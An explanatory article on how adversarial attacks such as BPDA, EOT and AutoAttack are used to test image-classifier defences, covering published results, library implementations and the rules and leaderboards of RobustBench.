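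∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker runs the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned image. This is the special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in which the backward pass treats the defence as the identity function. Researchers already knew it as the straight-through estimator.

Suppose a model takes a single input x and answers correctly when the margin 0.55 − q(x) is positive, where q rounds to the nearest 0.1. The input is 0.46 and ε is 0.12, so the attacker may choose any value from 0.34 to 0.58. At 0.46, the rounded value is 0.5 and the margin is 0.05. Small changes to x do not affect the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD started at 0.46 never moves. If the attack replaces q with the identity when computing the gradient, the slope of q becomes 1 and the slope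 of the margin becomes −1, so the attack raises x, here in steps of 0.05.

| Step | x | q(x) | Margin | True slope of the margin | Slope with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0 | −1 |

The second step flips the decision. The first had not reduced the margin, so an attack that ended when the margin stopped falling would have failed. A random start would have landed between 0.55 and 0.58 one time in eight and succeeded immediately, but only because there is a single input. In an image, thousands of random changes mostly cancel out.

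The general form of BPDA works for any troublesome layer, including one whose output does not resemble its input. The attacker picks a differentiable function that approximates the layer, runs the real layer forwards and differentiates the approximation. For entry k of a thermometer code with l levels, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which has slope 1 wherever the pixel is above the level and 0 elsewhere. For a pixel of 0.66, the attack adds up the classifier's gradients for the first six entries. (The paper states that rounding this function down recovers the encoding. That must be a slip, because the first entry, 0.56, would become 0. Rounding up gives the correct row. The attack is unaffected, since it takes only the slope from the stand-in.)

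The inventors of thermometer encoding designed their own attack for it, which reduced accuracy to 50%. BPDA lowered it to 0% at the same perturbation budget and to 1% at about half that budget. BPDA also defeated two of the input transformations, JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, using the identity function in place of each transformation when computing gradients.

### Why the forward pass keeps the real defence

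If the attacker used the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack would search for adversarial examples of a different model. If the margin in the example were changed to 0.52 − q(x) and the step size to 0.04, x would be 0.54 after two steps. With the identity on the forward pass, the computed margin would be −0.02 and the attack would stop with an apparent success. But the real model rounds 0.54 to 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.02. BPDA uses the real rounding on the forward pass, so it would detect that the decision had not changed, take another step to 0.58 and succeed.

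The point at which the attacker computes the classifier's gradient also matters. For a pixel of 0.66, the thermometer stand-in produces 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 and so on, where the real encoding gives ones. A classifier that has only received ones and zeros may behave quite differently on these fractions, and its gradient there is a poor guide to its behaviour on real codes. This probably explains why, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using it only on the backward pass. Against PixelDefend, using a stand-in on both passes did not work at all.

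BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step follows an approximate gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on the defence. They saw no merit in limiting the attacker's computing time, because making each attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust.

### EOT: averaging over the defence's random choices

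*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to make adversarial objects that fool a classifier despite changes in viewpoint and camera noise. The method optimises each example over a chosen distribution of transformations. A randomised defence poses the same problem, except that the defender chooses the distribution. A white-box attacker knows this distribution but not which transformation the defence will draw next.

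Let t be a random transformation and f the quantity that the attacker wants to raise. The attacker aims for a high value on average, and the gradient of that average is

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)))

The equality holds because an expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The approximation replaces the expectation with k random draws, which the attacker repeats at every step.

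The number of draws an attack needs depends on the noise. If the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, with normally distributed noise, the average of k draws has a standard deviation of 1/√k. That average has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
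| 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

With one draw per step, an ℓ∞ attack moves this pixel the wrong way in 42% of its steps. With 100 draws per step it hardly ever does, but 100 steps then take 10,000 forward and backward passes per image. Extra steps can partly replace extra draws. Over 100 steps with one draw each, about 58 move the pixel in the right direction and 42 in the wrong one, a net gain of 16. At a step size of 2/255, four net steps are enough to cross a budget of 8/255, though later steps will keep moving the pixel back from the edge. Ordinary PGD may therefore be enough to break a defence that uses mild randomness, but an attack on a strongly random one needs many draws.

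The attack also has to draw new random samples at each step. The inventors of random resizing and padding had attacked their own defence using a small, fixed set of arrangements, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. The inventors had dismissed an attack over more arrangements as "computationally impossible", but EOT does not need to try all 12,528 arrangements, because a new sample at each step represents them well enough. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%. It also made the model assign every image to a wrong class chosen in advance at random, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

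Attacking some defences requires both techniques. Two of the input transformations rebuild the image through random, non-differentiable steps. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other (image quilting) replaces small patches with patches from clean images. The attacker runs BPDA on several random draws and averages the results. The paper that proposed these transformations had reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest ones and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

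### Reparameterisation, and where it fell short

When a defence runs a long search, the attacker can try to avoid differentiating it. Let f be the classifier and g the search, and suppose there is a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z) and optimises z. The defended model's output is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the gradient passes through h once instead of through hundreds of search steps.

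For example, a defence might search for the nearest two-pixel image whose pixels are equal. Every candidate of the form h(z) = (z, z) already has equal pixels, so the defence leaves it unchanged.

Defense-GAN relies on a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image resembling its training data. The defence uses gradient descent to find the z whose image is closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. Here the attacker can use G itself as h, and minimise

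‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

This has the same form as the Carlini–Wagner attack, with ℓ falling as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. With 50,000 iterations per image, which took less than a minute, the search succeeded every time. The average change was 0.0027 in the units of the table, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. So the generator can produce adversarial examples, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them on unchanged.

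The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly. When it received one of these images, its gradient descent ended at a slightly different one, which often undid the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used BPDA, which reduced the accuracy to 55%. They list the defence as partially circumvented because its principle fails completely and only the imperfect search protects it. That describes the idea fairly, but an evaluator judging the software as it stands can claim only the reduction to 55%.

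BPDA also broke PixelDefend, with the identity function standing in for the whole search, and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. Reparameterisation, the remedy proposed for vanishing and exploding gradients, therefore broke neither of the two defences of that type as actually built. High-confidence adversarial examples, rather than any of the three techniques, broke LID. Although they were made without regard for the detector, it passed 97% of them as harmless, and they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015. The 5% in the table presumably includes the few that the detector caught. LID was never intended as a defence, but the paper that introduced it had argued that it was hard to evade.

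### Why adversarial training held

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not the operations it performs. The finished model has no rounding, random choices or inner search, so an ordinary backward pass returns its true gradient, which is useful to an attacker. Optimisation attacks on the model of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on about half of the images. The defence held because Mądry and colleagues had already tested it with an effective attack, and the 47% in the table is close to the 45.8% they had measured with twenty steps of PGD.

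The quality of adversarial training depends on the attack used in it. One network with thermometer encoding was trained on adversarial examples from an attack by the encoding's inventors. It scored 80% against that attack but 30% under BPDA, well below adversarial training without the encoding, because it had learned to resist a weak attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model brought no gain either.

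Cascade adversarial training held in the same sense, but at a much lower accuracy. Its inventors had run a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70%. Training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks under other norms.

### An attack on the wrong version of a defence

One entry in the 2018 table later needed a correction. SAP gives each neuron in a layer a share pⱼ equal to the size of its output divided by the sum of all the sizes. It then makes r random draws according to these shares and sets to zero every neuron that it never draws. A neuron survives with probability

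qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

and SAP divides its output by qⱼ to make up for the neurons it drops. The original paper recommends setting r to the number of neurons in the layer and averaging the model's output over several forward passes.

When Carlini reimplemented SAP for the study, he left out the averaging. A single pass is noisier, so he had to double r to recover the published accuracy on clean images. For a layer of 1,000 equally active neurons, doubling r raises each neuron's chance of being kept from 63% to 86%. The attack was therefore run against a version of SAP with far less randomness than SAP's inventors intended.

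In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) restored the recommended r and averaged 100 passes. The 2018 attack, which averaged gradients over ten draws, no longer worked, and even after more than 10,000 iterations it produced the chosen wrong class for less than half of the images. Examples made on the network without SAP produced the chosen class for 70% when they were replayed on the defended network. An attack that ignores the defence should not beat one that has full access to it, so this was a sign of gradient masking.

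Replaying the examples also led Dhillon and Carlini to a better attack. They kept the random dropping on the forward pass but computed gradients through the network without SAP. This attack, BPDA applied to a random defence, reduced the accuracy to 0.1%. SAP remains broken, but the 2018 experiment had not shown it. They found the mistake only because both papers had published their code, and they think the unexplained need for a different r should have exposed it earlier.

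They also warn that BPDA applies an incorrect gradient, and that many attacks perform worse with it than without it. BaRT, a defence that applies random image transformations, had impressive published results on ImageNet. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed that the BPDA attack used to evaluate BaRT was ineffective and had probably overstated the defence's robustness. A failed BPDA attack therefore shows only that the particular approximation it used failed.

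### BPDA and EOT in today's libraries

Some of what took custom code in 2018 is now a default setting. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), users write an input-cleaning defence as a preprocessor and attach it to a classifier. According to *art.defences.preprocessor*, the library then estimates the defence's gradient by BPDA with the identity, unless the user overrides estimate_gradient. The identity is not enough for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into several, so ART supplies the approximation from the 2018 paper.

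The default identity gradient saves work but can fail without warning. Suppose a defence inverts the picture, so that a pixel x becomes 1 − x, then rounds it and passes it to a classifier trained on negatives. Ignoring the rounding, the true slope is −1, but the identity gives +1. Every step then moves the pixels the wrong way, the attack fails, and the defence looks excellent. ART cannot detect this, so a user has to check that the cleaned image resembles the original.

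The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's module for EOT, *art.preprocessing.expectation_over_transformation*, provides a fixed set of image transformations: cropping, rotation, brightness, contrast, two kinds of noise and zoom blur. Some exist only for PyTorch. The user must set the number of samples because it has no default. None of these transformations covers a defence like SAP, whose randomness is inside the network.

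Torchattacks has a version of PGD that averages gradients over repeated runs of the model. According to its documentation, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, the attack defaults to ten steps with two draws per step. In the example above, two draws give the right sign 61% of the time, barely better than one draw. A user who keeps the defaults can therefore truthfully report using an EOT attack, even though it does almost no averaging.

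AdverTorch, another PyTorch library, has a BPDA wrapper that lets the user supply a function to differentiate in place of the defence (*advertorch v0.1*, 2019). The library's tutorial, *Attack, Defense, and BPDA*, uses a single line to wrap the defence and name the identity as its substitute. Unlike in ART, the user has to choose the identity explicitly.

Foolbox has had such features, lost some of them and regained at least one. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* shows that version 1.3.0 added preprocessing with custom gradients, including the straight-through trick for images reduced to black and white. The documentation of Foolbox 2 describes a model that takes its predictions from one network and its gradients from another, which is all that BPDA needs, and a wrapper that averages several runs of a random model. The developers then rewrote the library from scratch for version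 3. Its current documentation lists only one wrapper, for changing the range of pixel values. The release notes copied by Safety CLI, a software-security service, mention an EOT wrapper after version 3.3.3 that the documentation omits. The next version, 3.3.4, was still the latest in May 2026, about two years after its release.

SecML-Torch uses the name EoT for a different technique, the query-based gradient estimate in its tutorial attack. According to SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.modular_attacks.eot_gradient*, the component picks random directions u, measures the loss at x + σu and x − σu, and averages the differences multiplied by u. This smooths a jagged loss and would work on the rounding example without a stand-in. From x = 0.46, some of the trial points fall below 0.45, where the margin rises to 0.15, so the attack moves x upward. The component averages over points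 near the input, and over a defence's own randomness only incidentally, because each query triggers a new random draw.

The component tries ten points per step by default, while SecML-Torch's tutorial uses 300. The tutorial attacks a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Foolbox's PGD fools it on none of five images, SecML-Torch's PGD on two, and the averaged attack on four. Five images are too few to measure success rates reliably, but the improvement from none to two did not require a better gradient. SecML-Torch's PGD returns the best point it finds, while Foolbox's returns the last one.

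### The parts that remain with the user

The stand-in has to roughly match how the defence's output changes with its input. The identity function often works for a filter that returns a slightly cleaner picture. An encoding requires the user to write a function whose slope has the right sign, and the best choice for SAP was the whole network without the defence. No library can infer the right stand-in from the code of an arbitrary defence.

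The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradients are, which varies between defences. A user can measure the noise by computing the gradient many times at the same point and comparing its mean with its spread, or double the number of draws until the defence's accuracy stops falling. Ten draws seemed enough for SAP in 2018 but failed on the correct version of SAP two years later.

The attack must also run on the whole defence. A library's attack works only on the model object that the user passes to it, so that object has to include every filter, random choice, averaging step and detector, exactly as the defender will use them. If the object reuses the same random seed on every call, the attack overfits to a single random draw. Carlini's version of SAP lacked only the averaging step, and this omission invalidated the result.

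A wrapper that runs without errors may still return wrong gradients. The Foolbox 2 documentation warns that "the gradient can be wrong" even for a model it classes as differentiable; the class guarantees only that a gradient is available to an attack. Evaluators of defences that clean images with diffusion models later used wrong gradients that they believed to be exact.

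## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one fixed test for every defence

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could fail to test a defence properly, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. The user supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and ε.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients.

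### A step size that adjusts itself

In ordinary PGD, the user sets the step size α once. If α is too large, the attack keeps overshooting, and if it is too small, the attack explores little of the allowed region. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running 1,000 steps is weak evidence that an attack was strong.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then reviews its progress at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps and the second 19% later, and each further gap is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 steps, so the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

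1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and has found no higher loss since then.

There are 19 steps between the first two checkpoints, so the first condition holds if 14 or fewer of them raised the loss. The second condition catches a search that is cycling. If the loss repeatedly rises for four steps and drops back on the fifth, the attack makes no progress, but the first condition does not hold because about 80% of the steps raise the loss.

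Each time APGD halves its step size, it restarts from the best point it has found. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and seven halvings reduce it to 0.125/255. APGD therefore explores the whole allowed region early on, then refines a promising point. It also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. The best single version of PGD lowered average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD lowered it to 54.00%. Switching APGD to a new loss lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

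### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 changes none of its decisions, because the highest logit stays the highest, but it can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 5 and the two other classes have 3 and 1, the softmax function gives the correct class a probability of about 87%. After multiplication, the logits are 500, 300 and 100, and the more likely wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for the usual 32-bit numbers to represent, so the computer stores 0 for the wrong classes and 1 for the correct one.

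Let p be the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p − 1) · ∇(correct logit) + the sum, over the wrong classes, of each class's probability · ∇(its logit)

With p stored as 1 and the other probabilities as 0, every term vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its gradient was zero for almost every input value, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack much more effective. Without this rescaling, the network's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack suite.

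The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem without any rescaling by the user. Let c be the logit of the correct class, o the highest of the other logits, and s₁ and s₃ the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Then

DLR = −(c − o) / (s₁ − s₃)

In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With the multiplied logits it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5 because the factor of 100 cancels. Since multiplying the logits doesn't change the loss at any input, it doesn't change the gradient either. Adding a constant to all the logits also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

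The Carlini–Wagner loss is essentially the numerator of the DLR loss. It also avoids the softmax function, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Across the versions of PGD and APGD that Croce and Hein tried, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class with logit t:

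−(c − t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-highest-scoring class. With the old denominator, the loss would then be exactly −1 as long as the correct class stayed on top, and its gradient would be zero. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. On one defence, the targeted version reduced accuracy to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted version.

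A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the loss the attack uses. A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.49% with untargeted DLR and 0% with targeted DLR. Almost all of the drop therefore came from changing the loss, not from using nine targets.

### FAB and Square Attack

The third part, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), is a minimum-norm attack like Carlini and Wagner's. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point and moves towards it, while trying to stay as close as possible to the original image. AutoAttack counts the defence as having failed on an image if FAB finds a change no larger than ε that causes a misclassification. The original version of FAB computes gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore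 uses a targeted version, which again targets nine wrong classes.

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the fourth part in *Square Attack* (2020). This attack uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking does not interfere with it. At each step it picks a random square region of the image, changes the pixels there so that the perturbation roughly reaches the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks when the gradients are good. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.28% under APGD with targeted DLR.

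| Part of AutoAttack | Effort per image | Models (of 49) where it alone beat the published evaluation | Largest gap behind the best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 45 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 steps | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

Every attack in AutoAttack failed badly on some model except APGD with targeted DLR, and even that was almost 12 points behind Square Attack on one model. Square Attack was also the strongest of the attacks on the MNIST models. AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. RobustBench runs the attacks one after another, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so weak models take much less time to test than robust ones.

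### The test on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with these settings on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers, 43 of them built for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. For 48 of the models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a published 64.25% to zero.

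In the one exception, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, compared with 52.81% in the defence's own paper. The paper's evaluation used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the published figures covered only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain differences of a fraction of a point, but it does not explain differences of 30 points.

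AutoAttack achieved this without any knowledge of the defences, which suggests that most of the original evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons, such as a poor choice of loss or step size. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

The AutoAttack paper uses a modified suite for defences that make random choices. APGD uses untargeted losses and averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT). Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and makes 1,000 queries instead of 5,000. The modified suite omits FAB because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where the next random draw can easily restore the correct answer. In nine tests of models from three papers, accuracy was always lower than published, and by more than 10 points in seven. One defence's accuracy fell from the published 52.8% to 26.3%.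 The randomised version in the released software contains only the two APGD attacks, so users who want a gradient-free check must run one separately.

### What RobustBench admits

A leaderboard needs the same test for every entry, but no fixed test suits every defence. When Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack, they dealt with this by restricting the defences. An entry must have:

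- **Gradients that are not zero in general.** If rounding or a similar step removes the gradients, an evaluator has to use gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, whose stand-in depends on the defence.
- **A deterministic forward pass.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and EOT does not always fix this. It also changes the meaning of robust accuracy, since the same image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
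- **No optimisation loop when classifying.** Backpropagating through an inner search is very difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually have to combine several hand-made losses to attack such a defence.

These rules would exclude six of the nine defences from 2018 in the previous section's table. Thermometer encoding breaks the first rule, SAP and random resizing break the second, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN break the third. The input transformations break the first and partly the second. LID is a detector rather than a classifier, so only the two adversarially trained models remain. These were also the two defences with usable gradients.

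Croce and colleagues exclude randomised defences from RobustBench but accept that randomness can help, particularly in defences with a proof. They promised to lift a restriction if a reliable standard test became available for the defences it excludes. They preferred a ranking with fewer kinds of defence to one with entries whose robustness was badly overestimated. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence against it, but its inventors cannot make up for that absence by running AutoAttack themselves and quoting the result beside the leaderboard's.

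New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers test themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on its authors' own AutoAttack run, but they mark it as unverified.

### The warning and the second column

A model can satisfy all three rules and still make the gradient attacks less effective. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that means more than 20. A drop this large probably means the gradients were poor.

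The warning came from one case, a k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack did much better against it than the white-box attacks, and the network lost even more accuracy when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts. The warning cannot detect a defence that defeats all four attacks. In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers also added automatic checks for models that break the entry rules, according to Ecosyste.ms.

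The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known figure, the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation. Where the second figure is lower, AutoAttack overestimated the defence's robustness. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a form on GitHub. The RobustBench developers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and they rank defences by the best known figure.

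| Model | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples replayed from the network it builds on |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, larger network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |
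| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 70.08% | 69.71% | Its inventors' own adaptive evaluation |

The stable neural ODE adds a block to an existing network whose best known accuracy is 66.56%. The block seemed to add almost five points under AutoAttack. But combining AutoAttack with adversarial examples made on the original network showed that the new model is about two points less robust than the original. The new model ranks sixteenth, although it would rank fifth by AutoAttack alone.

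MeanSparse inserts an operator into a network that has already had adversarial training. By AutoAttack alone, its larger version would lead the CIFAR-10 ranking. Evaluation with BPDA moved it to second place, below the same network without the operator. MeanSparse satisfied the rule about non-zero gradients, but an attack that did not use those gradients was still more effective.

### The leaderboard in 2026

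In April 2026, the RobustBench CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 had 99 entries. The top model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It is a large network whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. The model of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

The newest entries in the RobustBench ranking dated from 2024. When an index checked the RobustBench code in August 2025, Croce and colleagues had last changed it on 31 March that year. The AutoAttack code had not changed since 16 May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *fra31/auto-attack*, which last checked in September 2025. Neither tool needs frequent changes to keep working, and a fixed test should not change often. But the ranking does not show which defences are best in late 2026, and the second column probably has no independent figure for a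 defence published since 2024.

### Defences fitted to a known test

Anyone who designs a defence knows in advance which four attacks it will face and could tune it to resist them. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start and gave it as their reason for inviting adaptive attacks.

Even if nobody cheats, choosing defences by their AutoAttack scores can favour weaker ones. Suppose a group trains two versions of a defence. The first has a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack measures 60%. The second has a true robust accuracy of 57%, but its gradients are slightly misleading, so AutoAttack measures 62%. The group publishes the second because it scores higher. If many groups choose this way, published defences will increasingly be ones whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates.

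On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best known figure is below the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 99 entries. The difference is at most 0.13 points for 11 of these, all ordinary networks with adversarial training. The difference exceeds one point for only four: the two MeanSparse models, the stable neural ODE and the k-winners-take-all network. All four contain an unusual component that affects how gradients pass through the model.

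This is good evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some unusual architectures, but not that their inventors tuned them against the test. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack looks accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests, because equal figures may only mean that nobody has submitted another attack. MultiTargeted, the attack behind the 11 small differences, also resembles AutoAttack's own targeted attacks and might miss the same weaknesses.

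The second column corrects the problem only if someone writes an adaptive attack. The inventors of a defence are best placed to write one, but they have the least to gain from it.

### Perturbations that a detector can find

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that the test is unrealistic because a simple detector catches nearly all of AutoAttack's images. Their detector takes a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present, and feeds the result to a standard classifier such as a random forest. One version examines the image, the other the network's internal activations. They attacked networks that had received no adversarial training. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with the version that examines the image and a random forest:

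| Attack | Success without the detector | Share of adversarial images that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |

They concluded that the usual budget of 8/255 is too large and that such a severe benchmark could discourage useful defences. They also found that attacks became easier to detect as images got larger, and doubted that results on CIFAR-10 apply to realistic pictures.

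The table reflects the type of attack more than anything specific to AutoAttack. The detector catches PGD and FGSM just as reliably. All three can use the whole budget, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are minimum-norm attacks that stop soon after the decision changes. An undefended network changes its decision after a tiny alteration, so these two attacks leave very little to detect. Adversarial training is meant to increase the alteration needed, and most networks on RobustBench have been trained this way. The experiment does not show whether minimum-norm attacks would stay hidden on those networks. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with smaller budgets and found that other attacks still did better against the detector, so the size of ε does not fully explain the difference.

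None of the attacks took the detector into account, either, so the results do not show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

Their doubt about small images is reasonable, but on larger images they measured detection, not robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks ImageNet defences separately, with half the ℓ∞ budget it uses for small images.

### Attacks that beat AutoAttack

Researchers have since built stronger general-purpose attacks. Liu and colleagues report that their A³ attack reached a lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations. Croce and colleagues had said they would adopt a new attack as the standard if it needed no tuning and consistently beat AutoAttack across many models with a similar amount of computation. A³ appears a good candidate, but in April 2026 the leaderboard still used AutoAttack.

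Another rival attack addresses a weakness in the margin loss. This loss has two terms, the highest wrong logit and the correct logit, and an attack that uses it tries to raise the first and lower the second. Suppose that lowering a pixel's value raises the wrong logit steeply but only by a small amount in total, while raising the value lowers the correct logit slowly until the decision changes. The combined gradient follows the steeper term, so the attack lowers the pixel's value and gets stuck. Researchers call this problem imbalanced gradients. It differs from the obfuscated gradients described in 2018 because the gradient of each term is correct, but their sum moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

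A margin decomposition attack follows one term of the loss alone for part of the search, then returns to the full loss. In the example, following the correct logit alone would move the pixel up. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey with accompanying software, reports that this attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The count leaves out the size of each lead, and a lead of 0.05 points on 16 models would matter far less than a lead of 10 points on one.

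Where the size of the improvement is known, it is often tiny. An attack called MALT lowered the robust accuracy of two entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%. Such differences hardly affect a comparison between defences. If the maintainers replaced AutoAttack, they would also have to retest every old entry to keep the entries comparable.

### Two papers from 2026

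In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used AutoAttack as its inventors intended. They varied the activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, and measured how sharply it bends by its largest second derivative. In their main experiment, they adversarially trained 150 versions of one network and tested each on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The networks are deterministic, have smooth activation functions and run no inner search, so they appear to meet RobustBench's rules.

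Writing 150 custom attacks would have been impractical, and a uniform test mattered more for the comparison than a perfect one. The main danger is that AutoAttack might work less well on networks with sharper bends, making them look more robust than they are. That cannot explain the decline above 10, where these networks looked less robust. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between neighbouring versions are uncertain.

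*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. The randomness breaks RobustBench's second rule, so the researchers used the randomised version of AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. The network kept an average accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 across five trained models. That is almost three points above the best entry on RobustBench, but the tests differ, so the researchers cite the leaderboard only for context.

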